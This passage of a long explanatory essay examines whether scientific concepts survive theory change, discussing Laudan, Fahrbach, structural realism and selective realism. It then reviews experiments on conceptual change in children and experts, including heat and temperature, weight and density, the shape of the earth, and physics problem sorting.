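Fahrbach's own objection is that Laudan's examples are old. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. By his estimate, scientists have done at least 80 per cent of all their work since 1950 and at least 95 per cent since 1915. They had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century before he wrote, so all those failures fall within the first 5 per cent of scientific work.

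He also projects the old rate of change forward. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. Over 6 million articles now appear every year, so at that rate we should see a revolution every other month, but we don't. He says the most successful theories have hardly changed in the past 50 to 80 years, including evolution, the periodic table and the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease.

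Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, regards this as a tacit claim that our generation has a privileged position. When a quantity doubles every 20 years, about 82 per cent of the total always comes from the latest 50 years. A physicist in 1890 could have made the same calculation and added that the wave theory of light, including the ether, had been stable for the previous 50 years.

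Fahrbach's later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, puts more weight on how well scientists have tested a theory. It argues that today's best theories have had far more predictive success than any theory that was later refuted. This is a better argument. Every chemical analysis, for example, could have turned up a substance that isn't made of the known elements, and none has. But a thousand articles that apply a theory in the same way are not a thousand independent tests, and past theories often outperformed their predecessors too.

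The result also depends on what counts as one theory. Fahrbach uses the word broadly, and his list includes the statements that sound consists of air waves and that the brain is a net of neurons. Claims this general can survive almost any change in the details. He leaves out fundamental physics, where the changes have been deepest, because he thinks it needs separate treatment. If we split the caloric theory into similarly small claims, most of its laws would count as survivors and the fluid as a single failure.

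So nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often successful concepts disappear. The samples make it unlikely that most of today's well-tested concepts will soon be dropped, as phlogiston was, but Laudan's cases show that success doesn't guarantee survival.

### Do relations survive?

The mathematician Henri Poincaré answered the charge that science is bankrupt in 1900. He accepted that theories are abandoned, but held that the relations in their equations survive and that science can't tell us what the related things are. His main example was that Fresnel's laws can be recovered from Maxwell's theory. John Worrall used the same example in 1989 when he introduced *structural realism* into the current debate. Worrall argued that we should believe what a successful theory implies about structure and suspend judgement about the nature of the objects.

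The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann objected to this reasoning. Scientists have replaced equations as well as objects, he argued, so if past failures discredit atoms, they also discredit the equations. Within about a decade, experiments on the random motion of tiny particles in a liquid had persuaded most of the sceptics that atoms exist, and physicists kept atoms as well as the equations that described them.

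Whether people say an object survived can also depend partly on naming. Physicists dropped the word "ether" and kept "atom". Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the modern electromagnetic field has more in common with the ether than modern atoms have with the indivisible particles of the ancient Greeks.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a logical problem for an earlier form of structural realism that Bertrand Russell had defended. Suppose all we know about three unobserved objects is that *some* relation puts them in order. This is true of any three objects, because we can list them in any order, and each list defines such a relation. The claim therefore tells us only how many objects there are. The same is true of more complicated patterns, as long as there are enough objects. According to Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Newman's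 charge is that structural realism is either trivial or false.

Structural realists usually express a theory's claims about structure with a *Ramsey sentence*, which replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that." For phlogiston, part of the sentence might read: "There is a property such that a metal forms a calx in hot air if and only if it has this property, and gives off inflammable air in acid if and only if it has this property." This has empirical content because it implies that the same metals pass both tests, which is false for copper. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against the common mistake of thinking that a Ramsey sentence states only how many objects there are. The sentence also requires the theory to fit the observations. Newman's objection is that, beyond this fit, it only places a condition on the number of objects.

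That is still a serious problem for Worrall, who wanted knowledge of the relations behind the observations. He could say that the theory describes real relations, such as causal ones, and not arbitrary lists, but then he claims to know more about the relations than their structure. Votsis replies that Newman has not shown structural claims to be uninformative.

Anyone who looks for an old concept inside a new description faces a similar difficulty, because we can nearly always find a match if we are free to pair old items with new ones. The match between Fresnel and Maxwell is convincing because physicists can't choose the pairing freely. The amplitudes in both theories have to give the measured brightness of the same reflected ray, and the assumptions in Fresnel's derivation have counterparts in Maxwell's theory.

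### Do the working parts survive?

Psillos's defence of the laws of caloric is an example of *selective realism*, the view that we should believe only the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depended on. If scientists later drop only the "idle parts", as Kitcher called them in 1993, Laudan's list is not an objection to this view.

Kyle Stanford objects that selective realists use hindsight to identify which parts of a theory were responsible for its success. They use current science to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts mattered to its success, so it is unsurprising that the two judgments agree. Scientists at the time could misjudge which parts mattered. For example, Laudan reports that Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

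Psillos replies that the ether did matter to Fresnel's success, and that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. Laudan's objection, discussed earlier with the causal theory, is that this makes reference too easy. By the same standard, Aristotle would have been referring to paths through curved spacetime when he discussed natural motion.

Peter Vickers collected twenty difficult cases in 2013, looking for false theories that had made impressive predictions. One is Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron follows elliptical orbits and obeys relativity. His formula for the atom's energy levels matched the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. In 1928 Paul Dirac's quantum theory gave the same formula, apart from how it labels the levels. But Dirac's electron has no such orbit, and it has spin, which Sommerfeld's model lacked. The formula survived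 exactly even though its original derivation depended on the orbits.

Silicon Republic's *4 convincing scientific theories that fooled scientists for decades* describes another case, from embryology. In 1811 Johann Friedrich Meckel predicted that human embryos would have gill slits, because he believed higher animals pass through the forms of lower ones as they develop. In the 1820s embryologists found folds in the neck that looked like gill slits. These folds develop into parts of the jaw, ear and throat, and biologists now explain them by common ancestry. The article describes such misleading examples as rare.

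A method for identifying lasting claims in advance would answer the charge of hindsight. One candidate is Schurz's condition that several independent tests depend on the concept. Rivat's 2025 account of reference provides another for physics, where researchers can sometimes calculate the range in which a theory should stay accurate. Vickers suggested in 2022 that a claim is safe once at least 95 per cent of a large and diverse scientific community accepts it as fact. To show that such agreement can be measured, he and colleagues asked about 20,000 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About 6,800 replied, and the team published the results in 2024. Only later scientists can check whether claims that meet any of these criteria last longer.

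### Would other observers keep the same concepts?

All the scientists in these studies were human, and most of them learned from their predecessors. A thousand changes of theory within one tradition therefore provide much less independent evidence than observations from a thousand different kinds of observer would. Babylonian and Chinese astronomers identified the five planets visible to the naked eye largely independently, but both relied on human eyesight.

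Some of the continuity was deliberate. Niels Bohr required quantum models to agree with classical ones in the appropriate limit, a rule that an observer learning physics from raw data would not have. But Laudan found little sign of this policy outside mechanics, and he knew of nobody who had criticised the wave theory of light for dropping the mechanisms of the particle theory. Such a policy is therefore a poor explanation for the survival of Fresnel's equations. Anything that predicts how much light a pane of glass reflects at each angle has to reproduce the equations' results, whatever it was taught, but it doesn't have to describe light as a vibration.

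Other concepts may depend more on what scientists wanted to know. *Discarded theories* (2019) argues that every theory represents only part of the world, and that scientists replace theories when they become interested in things the old ones can't handle. An observer with different interests might never form some of our concepts, or might drop them without finding any error in them.

The historical record is most informative about the effects of new data and instruments. Astronomers still use "moon" and "star", even though telescopes and spectrometers gave them access to light their eyes could not detect or analyse. The record is much less informative about the effects of greater memory or imagination, because human brains hardly changed between Ptolemy and Einstein. A more imaginative observer might find the alternatives that Stanford says people missed, and then human history would understate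 how much that observer would replace. But limited memory can also make people drop concepts that an observer with more memory would keep, as in the four-state world.

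## Experiments with children: how early concepts split, merge and change

Unlike historians of science, psychologists who study children can watch their subjects' mental abilities grow. Memory, vocabulary and knowledge grow quickly between the ages of three and nine, and an experimenter can design a new task to find out what a child means by a word.

### Adding knowledge and changing concepts

The psychologist Susan Carey distinguishes two kinds of learning. In *enrichment*, children add facts using concepts they already have, as when a child who knows about dogs and bones learns that dogs bury bones. In *conceptual change*, the concepts themselves change. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, describe three forms of change and illustrate them from the history of physics:

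- *Differentiation* splits one concept into two. Galileo separated a body's average speed over a journey from its speed at an instant.
- *Coalescence* merges two concepts into one. Aristotle had separated natural motion, such as a stone's fall, from artificial motion, such as a stone's flight when someone throws it. Galileo treated both simply as motion.
- A change of *core* alters what is central to a concept. People had thought of weight as a simple property of a body, but Newton analysed it as a relation between the body and the Earth.

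Enrichment leaves the old distinctions in place. Differentiation looks like refinement because one label becomes two. Coalescence merges two labels into one, so if we know only that something is a motion in Galileo's sense, we can't tell whether Aristotle would have called it natural. The distinction is lost only if people stop using the original concepts. A child who learns that cats and whales are both mammals can still tell them apart. When the core of a concept changes, most of the old labels may stay the same, with differences only in unusual cases.

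### When heat and temperature were one concept

Differentiation is harder to classify than it looks. In a study published in 1983, Marianne Wiser and Carey argued that the Florentine experimenters had a single concept for both heat and temperature. These experimenters, members of a seventeenth-century academy, were the first to use the thermometer systematically. To measure a temperature, we wait for the liquid in the thermometer to settle and read its level. The Florentines more often recorded how fast or how far the liquid moved, and took this to show the strength of the heat.

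A hotter object can give off less heat than a cooler one. A hundred grams of water at 90°C is hotter than a kilogram at 40°C, but the kilogram can melt more than four times as much ice. Joseph Black separated the concepts of heat and temperature in the eighteenth century. Smith and colleagues explain that he used heat to explain how much snow melts and temperature to explain when water freezes or boils, and that he had laws relating the two.

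An undifferentiated concept therefore differs from a merely coarse one, because knowing the finer details doesn't settle how someone will apply it. "Dog" is coarse because it ignores differences between breeds, but an animal's breed always settles whether it is a dog. Now suppose a Florentine has to say which of two pans of water is hotter. In one comparison out of five, the pan with more heat has the lower temperature, and he is then equally likely to go by heat or by temperature. Even if we know the heat and temperature of both pans exactly, an average of 0.2 bits of uncertainty remains about his answer. We could reduce that uncertainty by finding out what he was doing at the time, since someone who was melting ice would probably go by how much ice each pan melted. Splitting such a concept is a refinement only to the extent that its two components agree.

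Although the Florentines noticed both how hot things felt and how much they could melt, Smith and colleagues do not credit them with two concepts, because, they argue, the number of concepts depends on the theory in which people use them. The Florentines did not use these two components of their concept to explain different things, had no separate laws for them and never asked how they were related. Kuhn, whose account of differentiation Smith and colleagues follow, argued that such a concept is not confused in itself but causes trouble when people apply it to cases in which the components do not vary together.

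John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote to Carey to thank her for the Florentine study. He told her he believed all concepts except mathematical ones were confused to some extent, and he connected this with the design of intelligent programs (McCarthy, 1983). If he was right, there will rarely be an exact function from new concepts to old ones, even when people would say the old concept survived.

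Students have similar trouble with heat. Clough and Driver interviewed 84 students in three age groups and found that the older students still held many of the younger ones' ideas about heat and temperature. Wiser and Amin (2001), in *Is heat hot?*, had some success teaching the subject by integrating the everyday view with the scientific one. Young adolescents found it difficult to treat the two views as equally valid alternatives.

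### Weight and density

Smith and colleagues looked for an undifferentiated concept in 78 children aged three to nine. They began with size and weight, which the Swiss psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had sometimes described as a single concept in young children.

The children predicted which of eight cubes would fit into a box and, in another task, which of them would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse and squash a toy alligator. Some cubes were large but light, such as a polystyrene one, and others were small but heavy, such as a steel one. If the children had a single concept for size and weight, these cubes should have caused extra errors, but they did not. The children made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. They made more errors about the bridge, but these were slightly more common for cubes whose size and weight went together.

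Piaget and Inhelder had also found that children asked to make a clay ball weigh the same as a wax ball will make it the same size. Smith and colleagues got a similar result when the three- to seven-year-olds had to match pieces of wax and clay, or steel and aluminium. But when the children could pick up unfamiliar materials before comparing their weights, 78 per cent did so. They knew that size was a rough guide to weight and preferred not to rely on it.

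The result was different for weight and density. The experimenters showed each child that steel is heavier than aluminium of the same size, then covered ten blocks with yellow paper and asked the child to sort them into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family". The two smallest steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams, and the two largest aluminium blocks weighed 263 and 300 grams. A child who sorted by weight alone would misplace at least some of these four blocks, which accounted for 85 per cent of all errors.

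In two further tasks, children compared pairs of objects. In one, the child held a small steel block and a heavier aluminium one and had to say which was steel. In the other, the child held two uncovered cylinders and had to say whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". The table combines the results of all three tasks.

| Age | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Mixture of weight and heaviness for size | Density separate from weight |
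|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Smith and colleagues concluded that children at first use "heavy" to mean only that something feels heavy. They then add *heavy for its size* to the same concept, without realising they need to keep the two apart, and later separate them. On this account the undifferentiated concept is a middle stage, whereas Piaget and others had thought it came first.

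A simpler explanation is that the children understood density but found the comparisons hard. To recognise the steel block in the paired task, a child has to notice that the larger aluminium block is heavier, but not by as much as it would be if both blocks were the same metal. Smith and colleagues found that difficulty did matter. Children with mixed answers were more likely to put a troublesome block in the right family if they had recently handled a block of similar size made of the other metal.

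However, difficulty does not explain errors in the opposite direction. On a task that asked only which of two cylinders was heavier, eleven children seemed to judge by heaviness relative to size. Eight of them had also mixed up weight and density on the density tasks, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. They seem to have carried the idea of heaviness relative to size over to a question about plain weight. This is good evidence that weight and density were not properly separate ideas for these children, though there were very few of them. Smith and colleagues compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew, so the order of the stages is an inference.

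### Dividing matter and dividing numbers

Density is a property of materials, so a child who does not think of a steel object as steel all the way through has little reason to distinguish density from weight. Smith and colleagues interviewed 32 of the same children about materials. Even the four-year-olds knew that a cut-up paper cup is still paper but no longer a cup. But many of the younger children took "made of" to mean "constructed from". One explained that shadows "are made of you and the sun".

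In a second interview, with 24 children, three quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said a piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. Three quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. Many of the younger children also said that one grain of rice would not make a pile heavier, though they all agreed that many grains would.

The core of the child's concept of weight changes from how heavy something feels to how much the matter in it weighs. The old concept can largely be recovered from the new one, because children used "weighs nothing" for things too light to feel. The new concept also explains why they said a grain of rice weighs nothing, and why that is wrong, since a million grains would then weigh nothing too.

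To see how far the older children had taken this idea, the experimenters repeatedly halved a piece of clay and a lighter piece of playdough of the same size. Four of the eight oldest children, but none of the eight four-year-olds, said that the clay would always be heavier, however small the pieces became. Many of the children between these ages said that once the pieces were tiny, neither weighed anything.

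Smith, Carey and Gregg Solomon studied the same question for numbers in *Never Getting to Zero* (2005). They interviewed children in grades three to six at American schools, roughly eight to twelve years old. Those who mentioned without prompting that there are numbers between 0 and 1 usually also said that you could keep halving a number forever without reaching zero. These children were better at comparing fractions and decimals, and they tended to think that matter, too, can be divided without disappearing.

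A child who learns about fractions still treats the counting numbers as numbers, so in that respect the change is a perfect refinement. But the child has to give up the belief that every number has a next one, because there is always another fraction between any two. A concept can therefore keep all its members even when the child drops a general belief about them.

The parallel between matter and number also has a limit. TERC, an American organisation that develops science and mathematics lessons, points out that matter, unlike numbers, can't be divided forever. After about 76 halvings, each piece of a 4-gram lump of clay would weigh about as much as a silicon atom. Children who conclude that the clay never runs out have a better concept than before, but they will have to revise it again.

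### Animals, plants and "alive"

Carey's main example of coalescence is the concept of a living thing. Many young children say that animals are alive and plants are not. Adults put both in one category because both grow, feed and reproduce. In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), Carey argued that preschool children can't form this category because they understand animals mainly by comparing them with people. For example, they think animals eat because they want to, as people do, and they know little about what food does inside the body.

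To test this, Carey taught children that some creature has an unfamiliar internal organ and asked what else has one. When four-year-olds learned the fact about people, they extended it more to animals that were more similar to people. When they learned it about dogs, they extended it much less, and seldom to people. By about age ten, children no longer gave people this special role. Carey concluded that by then they had built a theory of how living bodies work, in which people are one species among many.

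John Opfer and Robert Siegler showed in 2004 that one fact can change how children sort things. They told some five-year-olds that plants, like animals, move towards things they need, as when a plant turns towards the light. Most of these children concluded that plants are alive. Children who learned instead that plants grow or need water were much less likely to do so. Perhaps the five-year-olds already had an adult-like concept of life as the capacity to act towards a goal, and only needed to learn that plants have this capacity.

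It is also doubtful that all children first reason about animals by comparing them with people. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin reported in 2010 that city children do this at the age of five but not at three. City children may pick it up from stories in which animals talk and wear clothes.

On either account, children lose little of their early concept. The things a four-year-old calls alive are roughly those that adults call animals, and older children keep the category "animal" after they learn to count plants as alive. The meaning of "alive" changes, but children can still make the old distinction using the word "animal".

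### Theories or loose pieces

Carey and her colleagues think that children's concepts belong to something like a theory. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, disagrees. *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle* (Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki, 2022) summarises his view that intuitive physics consists of many small pieces of knowledge that people pick up from experience and that particular situations activate. One piece might be that a greater effort produces a greater result. A person may apply it to pushing a box but not to a ball in flight, without noticing any inconsistency.

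If diSessa is right, asking whether a child's old theory of motion survives is misleading, because the child never had one. The child's pieces of knowledge may all survive as the child learns when to rely on each. Most of the old knowledge would then remain, but organized differently.

The weight experiments don't rule this out. *Heavy* and *heavy for its size* could be two pieces, and the training may have made the second come to mind more easily. Smith and colleagues themselves say that the children used whichever idea the situation made more noticeable. The theory view adds a prediction that related concepts should change together.

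There is some evidence that children's answers are consistent across tasks. In the interviews about materials, six children clearly took "made of" to mean "constructed from". When asked why a cut-up cup was still paper, five of the six either mentioned only how the pieces looked or felt, or did not know. Of the sixteen who understood the difference between tables and shadows, thirteen gave a general reason, such as that cutting does not affect the material. The 2005 study of numbers found similar consistency. But a child who is older or better at explaining things would probably do better on all of these questions, and that alone would produce some of the agreement.

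### The shape of the earth

The disagreement is sharpest over children's ideas about the shape of the earth. Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer asked 60 American children in the first, third and fifth grades to draw the earth and answer questions about it. Many said that the earth is round but also said that it has an edge or that people live on flat ground.

Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, argued that children's answers about the earth's shape come from trying to reconcile their initial belief that it is flat with what adults tell them, that it is a sphere. Some children imagine a hollow sphere with people inside, or a sphere with a flattened top. Others believe in two earths, a flat one where we live and a round one in the sky. Vosniadou and Brewer called these *synthetic models*. By their count, 49 of the 60 children used one model consistently, and 23 of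 those used the ordinary sphere.

On this account, children give up the idea of a flat earth only after they reinterpret the beliefs that led to it. The flat earth is then an approximation to the round one. Over a kilometre, the surface curves away from a straight line by only about 8 centimetres, so the ground looks flat. The belief that "down" is the same direction everywhere, which Feyerabend discussed, has to change more.

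Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki, Michael Siegal and others think the researchers' questions produced most of these strange earths. *Understanding the earth*, an online summary of the dispute, lists new studies from Australia, Britain, Estonia, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. When researchers let children choose between pictures or models, or gave them a globe to talk about, the children did much better. Frède and colleagues repeated the original task in 2011 and got similar results with the original scoring. But when they tested statistically whether each child's answers fitted together, they found no evidence of the naive models. If children answer from scattered facts, a few will by chance give a set of answers that looks like a hollow earth.

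Nobes and colleagues gave the original questions to 44 astronomers and astronomy students in France. The original scoring classed more than 40 per cent of their answers about the earth as unscientific. Most of those who described the earth's shape said it is slightly flattened, which is true but counted as wrong. The group also answered questions like those in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1994). Thirty-six of the 44 said the sun moves, which is also true, since it travels around the galaxy. Many complained about the question "What is below the earth?", because "the earth" can mean the planet or the ground.

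However, the astronomers' mistakes differed somewhat from the children's. When Nobes and colleagues used each astronomer's most scientific answers, 18 of the 42 who made drawings had a consistent scientific model and the other 24 had mixed models. None had a flat, hollow or dual earth model. Ambiguous questions can therefore explain inconsistent answers more easily than a child's consistent description of people living inside a ball.

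In a more informative comparison, Panagiotaki and colleagues (2009) gave one group of six- and seven-year-olds the original questions and another group a clearer version, which began by asking the child to imagine looking at the earth from a spaceship.

| | Original wording (42 children) | Clearer wording (85 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a flat, hollow or dual earth | 31% | 8% |
| Said the earth is round like a ball | 31% | 91% |
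| Said there is sky or space below the earth | 48% | 76% |

Vosniadou and her colleagues have found that children answer multiple-choice questions more correctly but less consistently than open ones, and they regard open questions as a better test of what children can work out for themselves. The spaceship might likewise remind children of a picture they have seen, but that would not fully explain why more of them also knew what is below the earth. The wording seems to have produced most of the strange drawings, though perhaps not all.

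If Vosniadou and Brewer are right, children replace an early model of the earth in several steps. Nobes and colleagues think young children have no view of the earth's shape until someone tells them about it. If they are right, most of what looked like replacement would be enrichment, because the children had no earlier concept to replace.

### What adults teach

Children can learn adult concepts from other people instead of discovering them. Agan and Sneider (2003), in *Learning About the Earth's Shape and Gravity*, note that the spherical earth is one of the first scientific models that children meet at school. According to Nobes and colleagues, parents and storytellers in Burkina Faso tell some children that the earth is flat and that the sun moves because it wants to, while their schools teach the scientific account. These children accept the scientific account more slowly than children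 who hear it from everyone.

Teachers also choose which evidence children see. TERC found that most third graders could more easily accept that matter has pieces too small to see than that those pieces have weight. In its lessons, it therefore asks students what would happen to the weight of a 4-gram piece of clay if someone kept halving it. Smith, in *The Child's Ideas for Grade 5, 1. Water, a Liquid*, recommends showing pupils puzzling things, such as an ice cube that weighs the same after it melts, and then explaining them with a model of tiny particles. She admits that this does not prove the theory to them.

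Carey, in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, describes a paradox in science teaching. Students understand something new by connecting it with what they already know, yet the lessons aim to replace what they already know. Adults also knew which concepts the children were supposed to learn and helped them learn those concepts, so if children end up with adult concepts, we can't conclude that any observer with more memory and experience would do the same.

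The experiments also can't separate the effects of teaching from those of growing up. The Florentines are a useful comparison because they were adults and still did not distinguish heat from temperature. Nobody could teach them the distinction, which Black drew about a century later.

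## Experiments with experts: new concepts beside old ones

Most experts learn their field as adults, so experiments with them can separate the effects of learning from those of growing up. Psychologists can also compare an expert with a novice of the same age, or the same expert's performance inside and outside their field.

### Dogs, birds and finer categories

When people see a picture of a robin, most call it a "bird", not an "animal" or a "robin". Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed in 1976 that people usually name things at this middle level of detail, which the researchers called the *basic level*, and are quickest to confirm that a picture belongs to a category at that level. But one participant, an aeroplane mechanic, answered questions about aeroplanes quite differently from the others, which suggested that the preferred level might depend on what a person knows.

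In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested this with dog experts and birdwatchers, twelve of each in every experiment. All had at least ten years' experience, and none knew both subjects well, so each group could serve as novices about the other's animals. They first had two minutes to list the characteristics of each category. Outside their own field, they listed many for "dog" or "bird" but added few for particular kinds, such as beagles or robins. In their own field, they added almost as many for particular kinds as they listed for the basic category.

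When they then named pictures as quickly as possible, they used specific names for 57 per cent of the pictures from their own field and 21 per cent of those from the other. In a third experiment they read a word, saw a picture and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. The table gives their average response times, in milliseconds, when the word matched the picture.

| Group and pictures | Specific kind, such as "beagle" | "Dog" or "bird" |
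|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 |

Outside their field, both groups took about 90 milliseconds longer to confirm a specific kind than a basic category, but within it the difference almost disappeared. The task was easier than identifying animals in real life, because participants saw a list of the animals beforehand and the wrong specific names were for animals that looked very different from the one pictured. But both groups did the same task, so its ease doesn't explain why expertise made a difference.

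These experts had refined their categories, since every beagle is still a dog. They also kept using the coarser categories. Dog experts said "dog" for 60 per cent of the dogs, while birdwatchers said "bird" for only 26 per cent of the birds. Tanaka and Taylor suggest the difference arises because birdwatchers spend their time identifying species, whereas most dog experts work with one or two breeds.

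Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe a downward shift, in which experts recognise objects at a more specific level. Tanaka and Taylor had denied that the basic level itself moves, because "dog" remains the broadest category whose members have similar overall shapes, whoever is looking. The two claims are compatible because the categories a person uses most readily can change without any change in how much the animals look alike.

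People don't always learn the coarser category first. Tanaka and Taylor cite research on the Tzeltal Maya, a farming people in Mexico, whose children learn specific plant names before broader ones. Expertise doesn't always sharpen distinctions, either. Gregory Murphy and Jack Wright found in 1984 that experienced clinical psychologists had less distinct categories than undergraduates.

### Sorting physics problems

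Physics students learn to group problems in a way that cuts across their original groups. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The students sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers.

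The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them or by words in the text. All eight put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two about blocks on sloping planes. Most of the doctoral students grouped problems by the physical law needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, so the doctoral students hadn't just divided the undergraduates' categories more finely. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

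In a second study, the researchers wrote 20 problems that combined objects and laws in different ways. Two of the problems were identical except for the question. A novice grouped problems with the same objects together even when they required different laws. He also classified two problems under energy because they mentioned it, although solving them required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 as the researchers had intended. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by both law and object, making separate groups for problems that needed Newton's second law but involved different objects.

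If objects and laws are evenly mixed, the experts' groups cut across the novices' as in the four-state world, and we can't infer which object a problem involves from the law it requires. But the experts hadn't lost the old categories. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes each to say everything they knew about various problem types. For "inclined plane", one novice described the angle, the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each, then described the same physical features as the novice. The sorting task couldn't show whether experts still thought of a spring problem as a spring problem, because it asked people to sort by method of solution.

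The experts reached their new categories by inferring more from words that novices also noticed. When eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the graduate students almost always chose words that the novices had circled too. But the experts also inferred features of the situation that the problem didn't state directly, such as a "before and after" or the absence of external forces. This is an example of an observer reaching new concepts by doing more computation on the same data.

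The experiment inspired many others, in physics and elsewhere, according to *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012). The original samples were tiny, and the second study describes how just one person at each level sorted the problems. Mason and Singh repeated the task in three introductory classes and found a much wider range of expertise among beginners than the original study suggested (*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*).

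It is also unclear whether novices lack the experts' categories or just fail to apply them. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011) point out in *Choosing the right solution approach* that novices may know the standard problem types but not understand a particular problem well enough to recognise its type. In that case, much of what looks like a change of categories would be better use of the same categories.

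### When scientific answers take longer

Adults who have learned a scientific concept often still respond as if influenced by an earlier one. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to people's naive theories when they learn more accurate ones. In their larger study, published in 2012, they asked students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible. Some statements were consistent with both science and intuition, and others were consistent with only one.

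| | True in science | False in science |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition agrees | A log can be cut in half | An idea can be cut in half |
| Intuition disagrees | A grain of sand can be cut in half | A shadow can be cut in half |

Scientific American reports that 150 college students were slower and less accurate in responding to statements when science and intuition conflicted. The statements covered 50 concepts in ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, and the effect appeared for 86 per cent of the concepts.

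Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same test to 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The older adults were just as accurate, but the conflict slowed them down more. That may be partly because people respond more slowly as they age, which tends to enlarge any difference in response times. The delay also appeared among the ten science professors in the older group.

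Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2009) reported that biology professors were slower and less accurate at judging that plants are alive than that animals are. Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) tested physical scientists on explanations that give natural things an unwarranted purpose, such as the claim that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. The scientists accepted more of these explanations when they had to answer quickly, although they did well on control statements. They accepted fewer overall than undergraduates did, but so did scholars of English and history, so scientific training may not have been the reason.

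Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, warn that these tests may not match the scientists' expertise. A string theorist, or even a biologist who studies reactions inside cells, may have no more reason than anyone else to consider whether plants are alive. Shtulman and Young therefore tried teaching people about the specific concepts in the test.

Shtulman and Young gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter, which explained the scientific concept and corrected common misconceptions. Students got 81 per cent of the counterintuitive statements on that subject right before the lesson and 92 per cent afterwards, with no comparable gain on the other subject. The delay for counterintuitive statements also shrank, from 138 to 101 thousandths of a second, but it shrank by about as much for the subject they hadn't studied, so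 the drop came from practice rather than the lesson. They conclude that learning science is "a process of accretion rather than refinement", in which people add new representations to the ones they have.

### A retained concept or a retained association?

A delay of about a tenth of a second could have several causes. People may still have an intuitive theory of life that competes with the scientific one. Or they may merely associate being alive with moving, without using this association to explain or predict anything.

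Another possible explanation for the delay, unrelated to childhood ideas, is that people take longer to confirm that something belongs to a category if it is an atypical member. Tanaka and Taylor mention research showing that people recognise a penguin as a penguin faster than they recognise it as a bird. If plants are atypical living things in the same sense, and air is an atypical kind of matter, we would expect slow answers even from someone who had never had a different concept. Errors in the other direction, such as calling a river alive, suggest that movement affects people's judgements, but either an old theory or a simple association could explain them.

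Some of the statements are also questionable. The test counts "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame contains hot gas and often soot. It also counts "heat increases an object's weight" as false, although relativity implies that warming a kilogram of water by 80°C adds about four billionths of a gram to its mass. Experts might pause over such statements because they know *more* science. But this can't explain the delay for clear statements, or the results of tests that use pictures. When adults decide which of two balls will float, they take longer if the wooden ball is large and the lead one is small, even though they know that wood floats and lead sinks.

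People with Alzheimer's disease provide better evidence that more than a simple association survives. Shtulman and Harrington recount that Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon found that these patients often named movement as a requirement for life. The patients gave animals but rarely plants as examples of living things, and they tended to judge that the Sun and the wind are alive. They had as much time as they needed, so these weren't hasty mistakes. In another study, Alzheimer's patients accepted purposes for natural things, such as rain existing so that plants and animals can drink, and preferred these explanations to mechanical ones.

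This shows that an early way of reasoning can reappear when later knowledge becomes hard to use, but not that healthy biologists reason this way every day. To find out, researchers would have to test whether scientists under time pressure can use an early idea to reach new conclusions. The experiments on purpose-based explanations come closest, because people are unlikely to have heard the explanation about moss before. But moss can protect soil, so a hurried reader might accept the sentence because it describes a real effect and miss its claim about why moss grows.

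### What brain scans add

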